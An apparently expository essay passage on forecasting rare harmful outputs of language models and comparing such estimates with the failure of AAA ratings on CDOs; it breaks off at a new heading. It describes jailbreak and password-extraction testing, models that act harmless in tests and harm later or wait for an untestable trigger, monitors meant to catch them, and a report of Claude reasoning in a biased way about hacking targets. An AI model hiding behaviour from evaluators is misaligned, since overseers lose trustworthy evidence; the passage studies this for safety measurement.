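Even very rare behaviours matter when a model is heavily used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, so a behaviour with a one in a million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day. Measuring such behaviours by counting takes many samples. If an answer to a prompt has a probability of one in 100,000, a million samples will contain about ten examples of it, and every other prompt needs its own samples.

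### The Gumbel-tail method

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a few hundred test queries to forecast the worst result among many thousands. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models. An ordinary test records only whether the model refused, so two refusals look the same even if the model had a one in 50 chance of complying with one query and a one in a billion chance of complying with the other. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities give information about larger deployments even when the test produced no failures.

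The method turns each probability into a score that rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

It keeps the ten highest scores from the m test queries and treats the i-th highest as the score that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would exceed. It then fits a straight line to those ten points:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. In a deployment of n queries, the highest score should be close to the one that a single query in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives

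ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues offer only an intuition for why the scores should have such a tail. Training a model for longer lowers its error along a predictable curve, and they suggest that searching through more queries works like more training. Their main argument for this assumption is that the resulting forecasts work well.

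Suppose the line from a test of 1,000 queries gives a probability of 10^−6 for the one-in-100 query and 10^−4 for the one-in-1,000 query. This tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, and if the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase does the same.

| Queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
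| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The developer of this model would probably see no failures in the test, but should expect a million users' queries to include one that gets past the safeguards in about one of every 15 attempts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on 19 kinds of request for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each kind, they had a model write 100,000 queries. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared them with the results on much larger samples. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

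| Quantity forecast | Test queries | Deployment queries | Average error, Gumbel tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 100 to 1,000 | None, as this is a rate | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

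An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but most forecasts were closer than that. Of the forecasts of the highest probability, 72% were within a factor of ten, which implies that the rest missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

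The last row of the table matters because small probabilities add up over many queries. If 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful answer, which software can calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling. That measure leaves out the same answer worded differently. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability for any query were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether that probability would exceed 50%.

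They also tested for misaligned behaviour, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving the model's weights elsewhere. The 100,000 test items were system prompts, which set a model up for a particular job. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the log-normal. When no test prompt had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the advantage was smaller. Jones and colleagues concede that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

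Jones and colleagues think that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. I'm less confident, because their largest deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, and going from 1,000 test queries to one day of ChatGPT's traffic is an increase of more than six. Such a forecast would depend on the line staying straight far beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

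### When the line is wrong

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecasts can fail on real queries. They took toxic prompts that users had written to chatbots and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Even when the tail is perfectly straight, the method has an opposite bias, toward forecasts that are too high. It assumes that one query in 1,001 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but averaged on a log scale, the true chance is about one in 1,800. This error misplaces the top points and makes the fitted line climb too steeply. The bias may explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

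Two other errors depend on the model and the queries. The true tail may curve away from the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The test may also lack some rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million and makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. If the ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare one, no method of extrapolating from them would work.

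Schwarzer and Niekum make forecasts more accurate by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test and a large mock deployment, use the test to forecast the worst results in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. Making the model riskier can also reduce this error. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure on new prompts rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method prevents this by using only the adjustments that would lower a query's risk.

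In the main experiment, a model must keep a password secret against prompts designed to extract it. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the error itself shrank about eightfold. Ordinary safety training and correcting the forecast afterwards each reduced the squared error by less than a factor of six. In a second experiment, where a small AI agent had to reach a goal on a grid whose rarer layouts contained many traps, the training reduced it by a factor of 14. A gentler version of the training, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

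To train a model this way, a developer needs measurements at deployment scale for similar tasks, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the technique only on new examples of the kinds of task they had trained on. It makes forecasts more reliable for dangers the developer has already studied closely, but it doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought to include. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from one model, which leaked the password in 388 before training and in none afterwards.

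### Making the failure common

An analyst can also measure a rare failure by importance sampling, which means sampling from an altered version of the system in which the failure is common, then correcting for the alteration. Suppose a model gives a certain bad answer once in 100,000 tries, and an altered version gives it once in ten. The altered version is 10,000 times more likely to give the bad answer, so each bad answer it gives counts as only 1/10,000. If 50 of 500 samples from the altered version are bad, the estimate for the original is (50 × 1/10,000)/500, or one in 100,000. In practice, the analyst calculates a separate weight for each answer from the probabilities that the two versions assign to it.

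Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with extrapolation from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. They used small models and estimated how often random text would make a particular word the model's top choice. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, and Wu and Hilton checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion runs.

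In rough outline, the activation method splits each set of activations into a part that favours the target word and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder. This gives 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 runs, some of which may produce the target word even if no actual run did. Importance sampling was more accurate than the activation method, and both outperformed plain sampling.

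*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested the same methods again and found opposite weaknesses. Importance sampling often found no text that triggered the rarest words, so it estimated their probability as zero. The activation method never did this, but it treats the two parts as independent when they aren't, and it tends to overestimate. The paper's own method was usually better when underestimates and overestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, the activation method could do better. I think the second comparison is the relevant one for catastrophic risks, since the purpose of these forecasts is to avoid an estimate of zero.

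These experiments concern single words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers to 313 harmful requests. When they took only its most likely answer, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer among the 10,000 ranged from 18% to 99.5% across the five models they tested.

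To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues made unsafe versions of the models by adding a fixed vector to their activations, and used importance sampling to correct for the change. This method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Microsoft's model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion in the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 in the worst paraphrase. The first estimate, based on 1,000 samples, may well be too low, but the gap would still be huge even if the true figure were much higher.

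Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of these paraphrases to forecast the worst results among the other 70%, which served as a mock deployment. The forecasts were close, but this was an easy test. Because they split the paraphrases at random, nearly every question in the mock deployment also appeared, with different wording, in the 30% used to make the forecasts.

Pernice and Aranguri have since reported larger savings in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They blend a model with a version of it that has lost its tendency to refuse, measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the unblended model. On one small model, this needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling. But that figure is for separating requests the model sometimes complies with from those it never complied with in 100,000 tries, which is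 easier than estimating each probability accurately.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. For events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. After training, estimates from 128 samples were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability 95% of the time. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion, but most of the evidence comes from small models and artificial events, such as the appearance of particular words, which they chose because they could verify the true probabilities.

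Importance sampling has a serious weakness, which Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. If the original model can fail in two ways and the altered copy produces only one of them, the estimate leaves out the other, and the samples may not show the omission. Liu and colleagues use only the original model. They pause it partway through many answers, copy the answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. A poor choice of which answers to copy makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

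### Estimating a failure nobody can produce

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, has the more ambitious aim of estimating the probability of a catastrophic output from a network's structure, without finding any input that causes one. *ARC progress update* (Eric, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a network produces a catastrophic output only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is one in 10^18, which is far too small to measure by sampling, but about a million samples are enough to measure each condition separately.

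This estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent, just as engineers depend on independence when they rely on three versions of a program not failing together. If one cause sets off all three conditions, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates this kind of error with a network that computes the same hidden quantity twice and checks whether the results match. They always match, but a method that models one layer at a time does not keep track of where the first result came from, so it estimates the chance of a match at 50%.

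When ARC published that essay, its methods had not beaten importance sampling. By 2025 its goal was to do at least as well as random sampling on any network. Eric reports an algorithm that seems to achieve this for networks with random weights, and substantial progress on two-layer networks with one trained layer. These networks are much simpler than the language models people use.

### From a rare output to a catastrophe

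All of this work estimates how often a model produces a certain kind of output. To get from there to an AI catastrophe, an analyst also needs the chance that such an output leads to one. Roughly,

expected catastrophes per year = N × p × h,

where N is the number of queries in a year, p is the average probability of the dangerous output, and h is the chance that one such output ends in catastrophe.

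At 2.5 billion queries a day, a dangerous output with a probability p of one in a billion would occur about 900 times a year. If h, the chance that one such output leads to a catastrophe, is one in a million, the chance of a catastrophe in a year is about 0.09%. If h is one in 10,000, it is about 9%, and if h is one in 1,000, it is about 60%. Better sampling can measure p more precisely but not h, which depends on who asked, whether the answer was correct and new to them, whether they could act on it, and whether anybody stopped them. The severity ladder for incidents has the same gap at its last step, because no serious event has yet become a catastrophe.

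A catastrophe may also require more than one output. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. Estimating risks over a long conversation would also require simulating the user, and estimating them for an AI agent working over days would require simulating everything the agent could affect.

The forecasts also require deployment queries to resemble test queries. Jones and colleagues assume this but note that it may not hold, because attackers adapt to a model and users find new things to do with it. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two sets of queries can look almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough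 deployment. A kind of query that makes up one in a billion has little effect on those measures but can determine the worst result among ten billion.

A model must also behave in tests as it does in use, which may be the hardest condition to check. ARC is concerned about systems that pretend to be harmless while they think they are in training and cause harm later. Such a model would have low elicitation probabilities in every test, and the Gumbel-tail method would extrapolate from them to a low forecast for deployment. Anthropic's finding that Claude had reasoned in a biased way about whether its hacking targets were real is a reminder that a model's beliefs about its situation can affect what it does.

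ARC hopes to catch these systems through their mistakes. Even a model very good at recognising tests should occasionally mistake one for real use, so its probability of acting catastrophically in a test would be tiny but still higher than a harmless model's. Measuring that probability requires a "catastrophe detector," a program that judges whether an action would cause large-scale harm. ARC's default plan is to give a weaker, trusted AI more time to examine each action, but it says it doesn't yet know how to build a good enough detector. A detector that only occasionally spots a disguised catastrophe would still help, because the estimate could reflect the small chance of being caught. If the detector could never spot a certain kind of catastrophe and the model had learned this, the estimate would miss that kind completely.

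A model could also behave safely until it receives a signal that testers can't reproduce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet. Running the forecasts on live queries, as Jones and colleagues suggest for monitoring, would remove much of the difference between test queries and real ones. But it would not warn anyone about such a model, because its elicitation probabilities would stay low until the signal came.

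## How AAA ratings failed on structured finance

By mid-2007, 37,000 structured finance securities in the United States were rated AAA, the top credit rating. Rating agencies had little history for many of these products, so they relied on models, and concluded that the chance of default was tiny. Fitch, one of the three big agencies, assumed that a AAA corporate bond had a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years, and used the same scale for structured securities. Within about three years, investors could see which estimates were right. Nobody has been able to check estimates of AI catastrophe this way.

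### Turning risky bonds into safe ones

In structured finance, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the money they pay. The bank divides these claims into slices called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche loses money first, and the senior tranche only after the tranches below it have nothing left. When the pool consists of debts such as bonds, loans or tranches of other pools, the result is a collateralized debt obligation (CDO).

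Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain tranching with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and otherwise pays $1. The senior claim on the pool fails only if both bonds default, while the junior claim fails if either does. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1% of the time and the junior claim 19%. If the bonds always default together, both claims fail 10% of the time, so the senior claim is no safer than a single bond.

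In both cases the two failure rates add up to 20%, because dividing the pool into tranches only changes who bears the losses. How much safer the senior claim becomes depends on the chance that both bonds default, which is

p² + r × p(1 − p),

where p is each bond's default probability and r is the correlation between the defaults. A correlation of 0.2 raises the senior claim's risk from 1% to 2.8%.

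A bank can repeat the process with the junior claims, which are hard to sell. Two junior claims from separate two-bond pools each fail 19% of the time. Pooling them and dividing the pool again creates a new senior claim that fails 3.6% of the time if all four bonds are independent. A CDO made from tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

### Forty pools of a hundred bonds

Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 pools, each with 100 bonds that have a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and repay half their value if they do. They set the correlation within each pool at 0.20 and treated the pools as independent. In each pool, the junior tranche takes losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the mezzanine (middle) tranche takes losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche takes the rest. They also combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared, divided into three tranches at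 the same cutoffs.

On Fitch's scale the bonds would have a rating of BB+, just below investment grade. The senior tranche, which makes up 88% of each CDO, gets AAA. The mezzanine tranche has a 2.07% chance of a loss and gets BBB−, the lowest investment grade, but 94% of the CDO-squared built from such tranches gets AAA. These are the ratings after changes to one input at a time:

| Tranche | Starting rating | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 | Default risk 7.5% | Default risk 10% | Default risk 12.5% |
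|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO mezzanine | BBB− | BB− | B+ | B+ | CCC | CC |
| CDO senior | AAA | A+ | BBB− | AAA | A+ | BBB− |
| CDO-squared mezzanine | AAA | B+ | C | BBB− | Below the scale | Below the scale |
| CDO-squared senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B− |

If the bonds' default risk rose from 5% to 7.5%, their own rating would fall only two notches, to BB−, but the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared would fall from AAA to BBB−. On Fitch's scale, AAA allows a default rate of up to 0.02% a year and BBB− means more than 0.38%, so the tranche's risk would rise at least 19-fold. If the bonds' default risk were 10%, the tranche would lose half its expected payoff.

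The CDO-squared depends even more on the assumption that the pools are independent. If all 40 pools had the same number of defaults, their mezzanine tranches would all take losses together, and the AAA mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared would fail as often as any one of them, 2.07% of the time.

The published figures don't match the stated correlation, however. Under the one-factor model, in which a shared economic factor drives defaults, a correlation of 0.20 gives the mezzanine tranche about a 9% chance of a loss and the senior tranche about 1.3%, which would give the senior tranche a rating of about BBB+. The published probabilities fit a correlation of 0.04, which is 0.20 squared. The senior tranche's ratings in the 0.40 and 0.60 columns fit correlations of 0.16 and 0.36, also the squares of the stated values. The simulation probably used the correlation itself as the weight on the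 shared factor, where the formula requires its square root.

Heitfield's *Parameter Uncertainty and the Credit Risk of Collateralized Debt Obligations* (2008) supports this reading. With a nearly identical pool and a correlation of 0.20, it finds a 1.07% chance of loss for the tranche covering losses between 12% and 15%. Coval and colleagues' conclusion that small errors matter still holds, and their own AAA rating appears to be an example of it.

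### Which ratings failed

Moody's reported in an August 2007 paper that no Aaa tranche of a structured finance CDO had defaulted or lost money by the end of 2006. These CDOs pool other structured securities, which by then were mostly tranches of subprime mortgage pools (loans to home buyers with weak credit).

Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, counted 727 of these CDOs, issued between 1999 and 2007 for a total of $641 billion. They estimated that investors would have to write off $420 billion, or 65%, across all tranches. In the average mezzanine CDO, which they define as one made mainly of BBB-rated securities, only about a quarter of the money ranked below AAA. If no more than a quarter did so across the whole market, the AAA tranches took most of the loss and lost more than half their value.

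The later CDOs did worst. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie 2011) reports that about 30% of CDOs issued in 2005 had an "event of default," as did over 70% of those from the second half of 2006 and over 80% of those from 2007. An event of default usually meant that the pool's value, after downgrades, no longer covered what the CDO owed its AAA investors. CDOs issued from 2001 to 2003 failed far less often.

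The best-known comparison between forecast and outcome, in Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), contrasts a 0.12% five-year default probability for AAA CDOs with an actual default rate of about 28%. Silver attributes the 28% to S&P's internal figures, so readers can't check which securities it covers or what counted as a default.

MacKenzie has a similar table with published sources. The forecasts come from CDO Evaluator, S&P's software for rating CDOs, so the table is easy to mistake for a record of CDOs. It actually covers the subprime mortgage securities that went into them. This is part of it, for securities issued from 2005 to 2007:

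| Rating | Assumed chance of default within three years | Share in default by July 2009 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12.5 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

*The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (Gelman, 2018) quotes a study by the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig that followed AAA mortgage securities to the end of 2013. Only one in 1,000 of those made from subprime mortgages had defaulted by then, despite the worst American housing crash since the Great Depression. The subprime securities had lost 0.42% of their principal, against 2.2% for those made from prime mortgages, the loans to the best borrowers. Both losses are high by AAA standards, since Fitch expected only 0.19% of AAA corporate bonds to default in ten years, and investors rarely lose everything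 in a default. But the 0.42% loss was small compared with the losses on the CDOs.

The order in which tranches take losses explains the difference. Cordell and colleagues report that losses on a subprime pool had to reach about 23% before its AAA securities lost anything, while losses of only 8% would wipe out the BBB securities. In early 2007, most analysts expected losses of 3% to 5%. The AAA subprime securities could therefore survive roughly five to eight times the forecast losses. A CDO made of BBB securities could become worthless at about twice the forecast, because all of its securities would fail at nearly the same point. About a quarter of such a CDO ranked below its AAA tranches, much as in a subprime pool, but that cushion gave them far less protection.

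The average default rate across structured finance hides the failure of the CDOs, because most of the securities in it were simpler. Some defenders of the agencies cite this overall record. According to IFR's *The road to credibility*, S&P found that only 0.7% of all structured securities originally rated AAA had defaulted over 30 years, even though 328 of 730 CDOs of the failed type were in an event of default. S&P has more recently published a much higher five-year default rate of 3.49%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods and S&P changed how it counts AAA securities in 2018.

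### A record made while house prices rose

The agencies' data came mainly from a period of rising house prices. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a March 2007 call with Fitch. Fitch said its model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a low or mid single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years. Asked what would happen if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period, Fitch said the models "would break down completely" and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

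Other firms also knew about this dependence. Cordell and colleagues cite a 2005 study by the investment bank Lehman Brothers that concluded that the protection for BBB subprime securities seemed designed for house prices that rose by 5% to 8% a year for the life of the loans. Slower price growth alone could therefore cause trouble.

A longer record would have helped only if it included a bad period. The United States had not had a large nationwide fall in house prices since the 1930s, and the agencies' loan data began much later. MacKenzie reports one estimate that losses on pairs of American mortgage pools had a correlation of just 0.06 for 1995 to 2002. The estimate may have been accurate for those years, but they did not include a national fall in house prices, the shared cause of losses that mattered most.

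### A correlation borrowed from companies

The agencies used the normal copula model to combine the risks of individual securities. A copula is a rule for combining separate probabilities into a joint one. The normal copula does this with correlated draws from normal distributions. When the draws are correlated through a single shared factor, it is the one-factor model that Pluto and Tasche used for bank loans.

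The model needs a correlation, and the agencies had few ways to measure one for mortgage securities, which had no stock prices to compare and had rarely defaulted. S&P tried to estimate the correlation from past data, but one of MacKenzie's interviewees said the data were too limited to give stable results. S&P used 0.3 for securities of the same type, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry. Moody's used a figure close to 0.3. These figures looked cautious because the measured correlation between mortgage pools was only 0.06.

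A CDO contained tranches of mortgage pools, not the pools themselves. Each BBB tranche already held a slice of the risk on thousands of mortgages from across the country, so the bad luck of individual borrowers had mostly averaged out. The remaining risk was a national downturn, which pooling the tranches could not reduce. The agencies gave credit for diversification twice, first when they rated the mortgage securities and again when they rated the CDOs.

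Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency simulated losses directly on the mortgages, recorded how often each BBB tranche defaulted, and found a correlation between tranches of about 0.8. They never wrote up the result because they knew their method was simple and rating these CDOs was not their job at the time.

In the one-factor model, the risk of an AAA tranche depends heavily on the assumed correlation and default rate. Consider a large pool of BBB securities, each with S&P's assumed 0.488% chance of default within three years and worth nothing after a default. An AAA tranche that loses money only after a quarter of the pool is gone has a 0.011% chance of a loss if the correlation is 0.3. At 0.8, the chance is about 0.5%, nearly 50 times higher. If the correlation stays at 0.3 but each security is ten times as likely to default as S&P assumed, the tranche's chance of a loss rises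 about 200-fold. S&P's default assumptions for BBB securities turned out to be too low by a factor of more than 100.

The normal distribution was another weak point. Heitfield notes that normal copula models that fit ordinary conditions seem to understate the chance of extreme losses. Under a normal copula, the rarer the events an analyst considers, the smaller the chance that a second security defaults when the first one has. Some researchers have proposed distributions with thicker tails, under which extreme events remain linked. A better distribution would have helped, but an analyst who used it with a correlation of 0.3 and a default probability of 0.5% would still have been far too optimistic.

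### Errors that data could not remove

Heitfield points out that even if the copula model were exactly right, an analyst rating a CDO would still have to estimate the model's inputs, and senior tranches are very sensitive to them. In Heitfield's example, the true correlation is 0.20. An analyst who sets it at 0.15 understates the senior tranche's risk by more than half, and one who sets it at 0.25 overstates it by 75%.

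Heitfield simulated what an analyst could learn from five groups of 400 bonds, each observed over a separate five-year period. Moody's corporate records from 1970 to 2008 provide about as much data, since they cover seven such periods. Even when the analyst had extra information on the bonds that had not defaulted, the typical error in the senior tranche's estimated default probability was 47% of the true value, compared with 9% for the bonds. Without that information, the errors were 67% and 31%.

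Even with good data and the right model, a senior tranche's rating is far less certain than a bond's. But errors of 47% or 67% are much too small to explain ratios of 76 to 332. Most of the failure must have come from conditions missing from the data and from wrong assumptions in the model.

### Adjusting the model's answer

The agencies also departed from their models. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs of all kinds that one agency rated between 1997 and 2007. On average, the AAA share of a CDO was 12.1 percentage points larger than the agency's model implied, and 84% of the adjustments increased it. The agency added 26.8 points where the model allowed the least AAA, an average of 42.6% of the CDO, and almost nothing where the model allowed the most.

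Griffin and Tang found that factors the model left out, such as insurance or an experienced manager, did not explain the adjustments, and that CDOs with larger adjustments had worse downgrades later. They also found that, before April 2007, more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only the agency's default standard for AA. Without the adjustments and the looser standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB.

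The agencies had a motive to be lenient, because the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. The banks also had the agencies' software, so they could test deals before submitting them and look for the riskiest pool that would still pass. There is some sign that poor assets ended up in the pools. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012), which uses data on the contents of 528 CDOs, reports that these assets were downgraded at least twice as severely as comparable securities.

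It is harder to say how much of the collapse this explains. On CDOs that lost 65% of their value on average, AAA tranches would still have lost a great deal if they had been 12 points smaller. MacKenzie also points out that the agencies collected fees for rating a CDO-squared made of corporate debt, yet modelled the underlying companies directly. One team was responsible for that whole job, whereas with mortgage CDOs one team rated the mortgage securities and another took those ratings as given. The way the agencies divided the work therefore seems to explain part of the failure that fees do not, although the fees gave nobody much reason to look for the mistake.

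### The chance that the model is wrong

An agency that said an AAA tranche had a 0.01% chance of default was reporting what its model implied. An investor wanted to know the chance of default, which also depends on whether the model was right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, write this as

P(event) = P(event | model right) × P(right) + P(event | model wrong) × P(wrong).

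Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.01%, there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and the event has a 10% chance of happening if it is. Then

0.01% × 0.99 + 10% × 0.01 ≈ 0.11%.

The total is 11 times what the model gives, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the second term. Even if a more detailed model lowered the model's figure to one in a billion, the total would still be 0.10%. To justify a lower estimate, someone would have to show that the model is less likely to be wrong, or that the event would be unlikely even if the model were wrong.

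In discussing arguments that a particle collider cannot destroy the Earth, Ord and colleagues separate errors in the theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculation. CDO ratings had all three. The normal copula was a doubtful theory of extreme losses, and the models assumed rising house prices and a low correlation between defaults. In May 2008, Moody's acknowledged that a bug in one of its models had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of structured products.

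Even a modest chance of error would have ruled out many AAA ratings. In Coval and colleagues' simulation, the CDO's senior tranche is rated AAA in the starting case and BBB− when the correlation is three times as high. Fitch's scale allows a five-year default risk of about 0.1% for AAA and 3.7% for BBB−. An investor who gave the higher correlation a 10% chance might estimate the risk at 0.37%, nearly four times the AAA limit. Coval and colleagues recommend treating the inputs as uncertain in this way, and accept that far fewer securities would then be rated AAA.

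After a disaster, the formula also helps judge whether the model was wrong or the world was unlucky. In the example above, if the event happens, Bayes' rule gives a 91% chance that the model was wrong. The same question applies to S&P's ratings, since its president told Congress in October 2008 that virtually nobody had anticipated what was happening. Griffin and Tang cite a study which found that investors had priced an index of corporate debt as if losses of 35% would occur once in 763 years. If such a loss comes a few years later, a mistaken model is a much better explanation than bad luck.

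The analyst still has to choose the 1% and the 10%. The record of similar models is a starting point for estimating the chance that a model is wrong, and that record was poor for new kinds of securities. To estimate the risk if the model is wrong, the analyst can fall back on a cruder method that doesn't use the model. Suppose a detailed model puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% a year, but has a 10% chance of being wrong. Tasche's conservative prior gives about 9% a year after ten years without a catastrophe. With that as the fallback, the overall estimate is about 0.92% a year, almost all of it from the fallback. The debate should therefore be about the fallback, and someone who thinks 9% is absurd has to justify a lower one.

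The correction can also lower an estimate. If a model gives a 30% risk but has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk is 2% if it is wrong, the combined estimate is 16%. Very small estimates usually rise because they have little room to fall.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The closest parallel in AI is a developer who multiplies the failure rates of refusal training, output filters and user monitoring. Like the engineers with three versions of a program, the developer is assuming that the safeguards fail independently. The rating of a senior tranche depends on the same kind of multiplication, and both estimates are only as good as the evidence for independence. But the developer can have testers attack all the safeguards at once and measure how often they fail together, whereas a rating agency could not cause a national fall in house prices to test a CDO.

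In both mortgage finance and AI, a period without a catastrophe can mislead because the dangerous condition was absent. For mortgages, that condition was a national fall in house prices, and for AI it may be a capability that no system has had yet. Mortgage analysts had more evidence, including the Depression, regional housing slumps and millions of individual loans, while someone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe has no earlier catastrophe to include in the data.

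Banks designed CDOs to pass the agencies' models, and AI developers can similarly train a model, deliberately or not, until it does well on the tests that evaluators use. The test result is then weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. An AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem that mortgage ratings did not have. The parallel with the agencies' fees is looser. Developers publish risk assessments of their own products, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but an AI company would also suffer in a catastrophe it caused. That should make it more careful, though Citigroup and Merrill Lynch kept many of their own AAA tranches and lost tens of billions of dollars on them.

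The comparison is weakest when people use it to argue that AI risk must be higher than the published estimates. Rating agencies gave probabilities of a few hundredths of a percent or less, so even a small chance of error was larger than the probabilities themselves, but many published estimates of existential catastrophe from AI are far higher. If an estimate is 10%, a 1% chance that the reasoning is wrong can add at most 0.9 percentage points. The failure of AAA ratings is a much stronger reason to distrust a claim that an AI system has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, especially when the claim comes from multiplying several small numbers.

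The AAA subprime securities that held up also limit the comparison. Their ratings relied on mortgage data and a large margin for losses, while ratings of the failed CDOs depended on another layer of modelling and an untested correlation. Some AI estimates are similarly close to the data. For example, an analyst can check the rate at which a model gives harmful answers to a known set of prompts by running more prompts. Estimating how often those answers lead to a catastrophe takes more layers of modelling, and so far no outcomes exist to check them against.

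## What human forecasters estimate, and how it can be checked

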